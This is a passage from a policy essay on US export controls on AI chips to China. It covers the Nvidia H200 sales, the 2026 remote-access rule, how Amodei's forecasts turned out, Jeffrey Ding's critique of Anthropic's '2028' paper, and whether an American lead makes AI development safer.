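Chipmakers could easily design around the early rules. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the Biden-era controls from the Washington think tank CSIS, officials relied too much on the speed at which chips exchange data, which a manufacturer could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. They also underestimated what a laboratory could do by linking large numbers of weaker chips. Chinese factories also did better than expected. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre processor,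 much more advanced than the equipment rules' threshold of 14 to 16 nanometres.

The H200 decision was a much bigger concession than the one on the H20. The H200 has more memory than the H100, which Washington had banned in 2022, and the same processing power. On the government's measure, total processing performance (TPP), it is almost seven times as powerful as the H20. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, arranged the deal with President Trump, and the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

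Few chips reached China at first, partly because Beijing was reluctant to let them in. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that H200 exports had been "minimal". In August, China let ByteDance and Tencent import some, case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in a single quarter and stopped shipping them. At $20,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 120,000 chips.

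The November 2026 rule covers chips that never enter China. The House had passed a bill on remote access in January, but it had not become law, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 chips of similar processing power, so the limit is low enough to affect training on that scale.

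The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. In announcing the rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation, to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

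### Nvidia's case for selling

Nvidia argues that China will have AI chips whatever Washington does, and that America is better off if those chips are American. Developers who use Nvidia's chips write their programs for its software, CUDA, and switching takes time and money. As long as they stay, American technology remains the standard, Nvidia earns money for research, and Washington can threaten to cut off supply. If Nvidia leaves, Huawei gets the Chinese market to itself, improves its chips with the revenue and eventually sells them to the rest of the world. Huang told a podcast in April 2026 that conceding the market is "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reported.

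This argument holds only if Beijing accepts dependence on American technology, and so far it hasn't. In July 2025 Lutnick said publicly that the idea was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Later that month Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tried to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

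Chinese companies want American chips more than their government does. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said the effect of supplying controlled chips would be "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's efforts to become self-sufficient. If the executive is right, selling Nvidia chips to China strengthens Chinese AI now without delaying the Chinese chips that would replace them.

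Huawei also can't fill the gap yet. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Controls on chipmaking equipment are a large part of the reason, so Nvidia's warning depends on those controls failing and would be more convincing over 15 years than over three.

Huang also told CNN in July 2025 that Washington need not worry about the Chinese army. He said it would not build on American technology because it couldn't rely on a supply that Washington could cut off at any time. This is a claim about intentions, like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and Huang offered it as common sense without a source.

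It is plausible that China's military would avoid American chips in weapons, since a government that is wary of them in its companies' data centres will be warier of them in a missile. But Chinese military buyers have wanted American chips for other work. CSET examined the Chinese army's purchase records from 2020 and found that American companies had designed nearly all of the 97 AI chips it could identify. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* lists China's top nuclear weapons laboratory among the blacklisted institutions that still got access to restricted technology. Most of this evidence dates from before the controls or from their first year, so the army may have become more careful since.

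Even if it has, Huang's point is not decisive, because an army can benefit from chips it never uses. A company can train a model on Nvidia chips and the army can run it on Chinese ones. Cutting off the supply of Nvidia chips afterwards would not undo the training. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* says controls cannot affect only the army, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to make the best commercial AI available to the army. Anthropic says the army is already buying DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

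Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 (PBS News, *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO*, 2026), after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. The scandal is a reason to check Nvidia's compliance, but it has no bearing on whether selling chips to China is good policy.

### How Amodei's predictions turned out

Several predictions Amodei made about chips in January 2025 can now be checked. He was right that American companies would have millions of chips. If the four largest spent only a third of their $650 billion budget for 2026 on chips at $40,000 each, they would buy more than 5 million that year. He was also right that Chinese chips would not compete soon. In November 2026, Bessent still thought they were "probably many years behind".

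Amodei's prediction that smugglers would struggle to hide even $10 billion of trade has held up better than the headlines suggest. Federal prosecutors have since charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion and that some of those chips may have gone to China. If a chip and its share of the server cost $50,000, the two cases together involve at most 290,000 chips. With the licensed H200s, the total is still well under half a million. Investigators have surely missed some shipments, but they would have to have missed a great many for China to have smuggled in the millions of chips Amodei had in mind.

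He paid too little attention in that essay to chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. His op-ed with Pottinger had mentioned data centres in other countries, but the essay discusses only smuggling. In 2026 Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on controlled chips in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. They had little need to hide this, because American law had not clearly forbidden renting chips abroad. Morrison Foerster calls the government's new assertions about past arrangements "contestable". The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes remote access as the easiest way for companies to avoid the controls.

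Amodei was wrong about how quickly Chinese models would fall behind. He argued that R1 had appeared at an unusual moment, when training models to reason was new and cheap, so several companies could do it well. He expected this to "rapidly cease to be true" as costs rose. Almost two years later, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai were all making strong reasoning models.

Between January 2025 and May 2026, America's lead in computing power grew, but its lead in models, measured in months, hardly changed. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that DeepSeek had come close to American models that were seven to ten months older. In May 2026 the Commerce Department put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Kimi K3 came close to the frontier that July, but government testers measured only its hacking skills, so there is no comparable figure for it.

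An eight-month gap could mean more in 2026 than it did in 2025, because the field may advance further in that time. The comparison also leaves out models that American companies have not released to the public, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which went only to selected partners. The real gap is therefore probably larger than the public one, though Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

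### Failed controls or leaky ones

A narrow gap between US and Chinese AI can support either side. Brookings can attribute it to efficient Chinese engineering under the controls, and Anthropic can attribute it to loopholes and copying that Washington should stop. Anthropic also says the controls have been "incredibly successful". No gap of any size could count against the controls if a wide one shows that they work and a narrow one shows that the US needs more of them.

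Amodei estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, which suggests roughly how far Chinese laboratories should lag behind American ones. If American laboratories have *k* times as much computing power and their training runs stay the same size, Chinese laboratories will match an American model after log *k* / log 4 years. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, America would have about 11 times China's computing power, which would give it a lead of about 21 months. If American companies also triple the size of their training runs each year, last year's models used only a third as much computing power as this year's, so the 4 becomes 12 and the lead shrinks to about 12 months.

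The result is close to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic says tighter controls could achieve, so its forecast is reasonable on those assumptions. Under the same formula, an eight-month gap corresponds to a disadvantage of only 2.5 to 5 times. Rented chips, distillation or better Chinese engineering could each explain the difference. It could also arise because national totals are a poor guide to what one laboratory can use, since America's chips are split among several competing companies, which also use them to serve more than a billion users.

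Evidence about how Chinese companies trained particular models would help distinguish between these explanations. If the best models were trained on banned or rented American chips, as American officials and the press have said of DeepSeek's latest, the loopholes matter. If a Chinese company trained an equally good model on Huawei chips, or with far less computing power than its American rivals used, the controls are weaker than Anthropic thinks. Distillation makes this harder to judge, because a model can be cheap to train when another company has already paid to produce some of its training data.

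The new rule on remote access is a better test. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until about mid-February 2027 to get licences, so models that come out in late 2027 should show the effect. If officials enforce the rule and the gap grows to a year or more, Anthropic's explanation will look much stronger. If the gap stays at eight months, Brookings' explanation will, and Anthropic would need to accept that result rather than point to another loophole.

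Counting each loophole as an exception overlooks how long Washington can take to close one. When the 2023 rules came out, CSIS was already describing how the Chinese company iFlytek rented Nvidia chips through other firms, and Washington took three more years to act on rentals. Amodei wrote that the controls would work if America could close loopholes "fast enough". A policy that is regularly enforced years late will produce a smaller lead than intended, and Congress should weigh that smaller lead against the policy's drawbacks.

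### Jeffrey Ding's seven objections

Two weeks after Anthropic published *2028*, Ding replied in his newsletter, ChinAI, with an issue titled *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He listed seven assumptions in the paper that he considered unfounded and compared the company's confidence to religious faith.

Ding objects that Anthropic's timeline keeps moving, from 2026 or 2027 in Amodei's essay to 2028 in the new paper. He says people have told him since 2017 that AGI is two years away. The dates partly support him. Between January 2025 and May 2026, a span of 16 months, the time left until the end of the forecast period fell only from about 35 months to about 31. But a forecast that slips by a year may still come true, and AI improved enormously over those 16 months.

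Ding's main point is that if the effects on national power take ten years or longer, the controls would have time to backfire. They would speed up China's own chip industry and lead foreign suppliers to rearrange their business so that future American controls no longer reached them. Someone who expects the decisive period to end in 2028 can ignore most of that. The case for a ban is therefore only as strong as the case for short timelines, even for someone who fully shares Anthropic's fear of Beijing.

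Ding also doubts that armies will adopt AI quickly. Anthropic says a government could put a new military capability into use "in weeks, not years". Ding traces this claim to a discussion of the speed of weapons development in Ukraine, and thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones there. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he studied more than ten technologies with many uses and found that all of them spread slowly. Electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than through dramatic new weapons.

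Recent experience with AI also gives Ding some support. OpenAI had a small team build a software product without writing any code by hand. Ding notes that for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's work, and that their main job became designing the conditions in which it worked. He thinks a whole army or economy would need far longer to make such changes.

A reader's reply printed below the article says that Ding doesn't take seriously the chance of massive improvement in a short time, and gives only one sentence to AI that improves itself. This is a serious gap in his argument, because AI might do some of the work of reorganising an army around it, which electricity could not. Ding's history is also a better guide to logistics and command, where thousands of people have to change how they work, than to hacking, where a small team with a better tool can do damage at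 once. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The hackers whom Anthropic caught using Claude in 2025 could also use it without reorganising an army.

Ding's third major objection is that Anthropic offers only two futures, an American lead or authoritarian dominance. He accepts that AI surveillance is a danger, but says much else would have to happen between China keeping pace and repression taking hold around the world. Americans once assumed that the internet would spread democracy, but it didn't free China, Russia or Iran. He thinks Anthropic is making a similar mistake by assuming that Chinese AI would spread repression. He also doubts that the American and Chinese AI industries are separate enough to choose between. Perplexity, an American company, offers its subscribers Kimi K2.5, a model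 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

Anthropic calls its scenarios hypothetical, so it isn't claiming they are the only possible outcomes. But its second scenario puts Chinese models "only a few months behind" American ones in 2028, which is not far from where they were in 2026, and China had not set the world's rules for AI by then. Anthropic can answer that AI will be far more powerful in 2028, but then the danger comes from the technology's power as well as the size of the gap. Two governments with very powerful AI might also deter each other or agree on limits, and Anthropic explores neither possibility in its scenarios. Ding says other scenarios are more likely but doesn't describe any, so his claim is hard to judge.

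He gives less space to his other objections. He disputes the idea that China would adopt AI faster if its models were nearly as good, saying that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate and that China lags well behind America in sharing technology between companies and the army. CSET, by contrast, thinks China is ahead in spreading AI. He finds some truth in the claim that the party would get a model like Mythos first, but says China's rules on reporting software flaws are vague and its industry ministry may not be able to handle all the reports. On distillation, he says a company that settled a case over pirated books for $1.5 billion is poorly placed to complain about copying.

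Ding adds that few people had criticised the paper, and that many of those best qualified to criticise it work for Anthropic or hope to.

If powerful AI is likely within a few years, as recent progress makes plausible, the fear of Beijing supports strict limits on chips, and selling China H200s in large numbers is hard to defend. If powerful AI is ten or more years away, the same fear gives more reason to limit chipmaking equipment than chips, because China needs the equipment to replace the chips it no longer buys.

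### Whether a lead would make AI safer

Ding's last objection is to Anthropic's claim that a close race makes companies careless and governments afraid to regulate, and that a large American lead is therefore safer. Ding cites a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

In that model, each team has a level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. If precautions range from 0 to 1, a team with a skill of 3 can take every precaution and still score 2, which beats a rival with a skill of 1.5. But if the rival has a skill of 2.8 and takes no precautions, the leader must keep its precautions below 0.2 to win. The model therefore supports Anthropic on the size of the lead. The passage that Ding quotes is about the number of teams. In the model, adding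 teams raises the risk when skill counts for little, but can lower it when skill counts for a lot.

But the model treats each side as a single team. Anthropic's closest rivals are OpenAI and Google, and a two-year American lead over China would not put Anthropic ahead of them. American companies would need an agreement or a law to turn their country's lead into time for safety work. They led by some months throughout 2025 and 2026 and mostly used that time to release better models, though OpenAI paused some of its work in September 2026. Chip controls could at most make such a law feasible.

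Anthropic also says talks with China will go best when America has a large advantage. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, CBS News reported. On 19 November in Shenzhen they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect this, AsiaOne reported. These agreements came while Chinese models were close behind American ones, so a large advantage was evidently not necessary to reach them.

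The Shenzhen agreement also counts against the strongest opposing view, that controls make cooperation impossible. Commerce announced its remote access rule three days before the agreement, and Beijing signed anyway. Biden and Xi had made a similar promise about nuclear weapons in 2024, two years after the first controls. But promises to keep humans involved are easy to make, because neither government wants to give a machine control of its army and neither can check what the other does. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips remained open.

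Controls may do more harm to agreements that need checking. Ding suggests that verification built into chips might show inspectors how much computing a data centre is using and whether someone is training a very large model. Such a system would be easier to set up if both countries used chips from a few suppliers they had agreed to trust. Chinese regulators already suspect American chips of containing back doors, and a complete ban would push China towards chips that American inspectors know little about. Ding accepts that the controls might be justified despite this drawback, but wants their supporters to acknowledge it. In its paper, Anthropic supports both tighter chip controls and talks on safety, but does not discuss how one might hinder the other.
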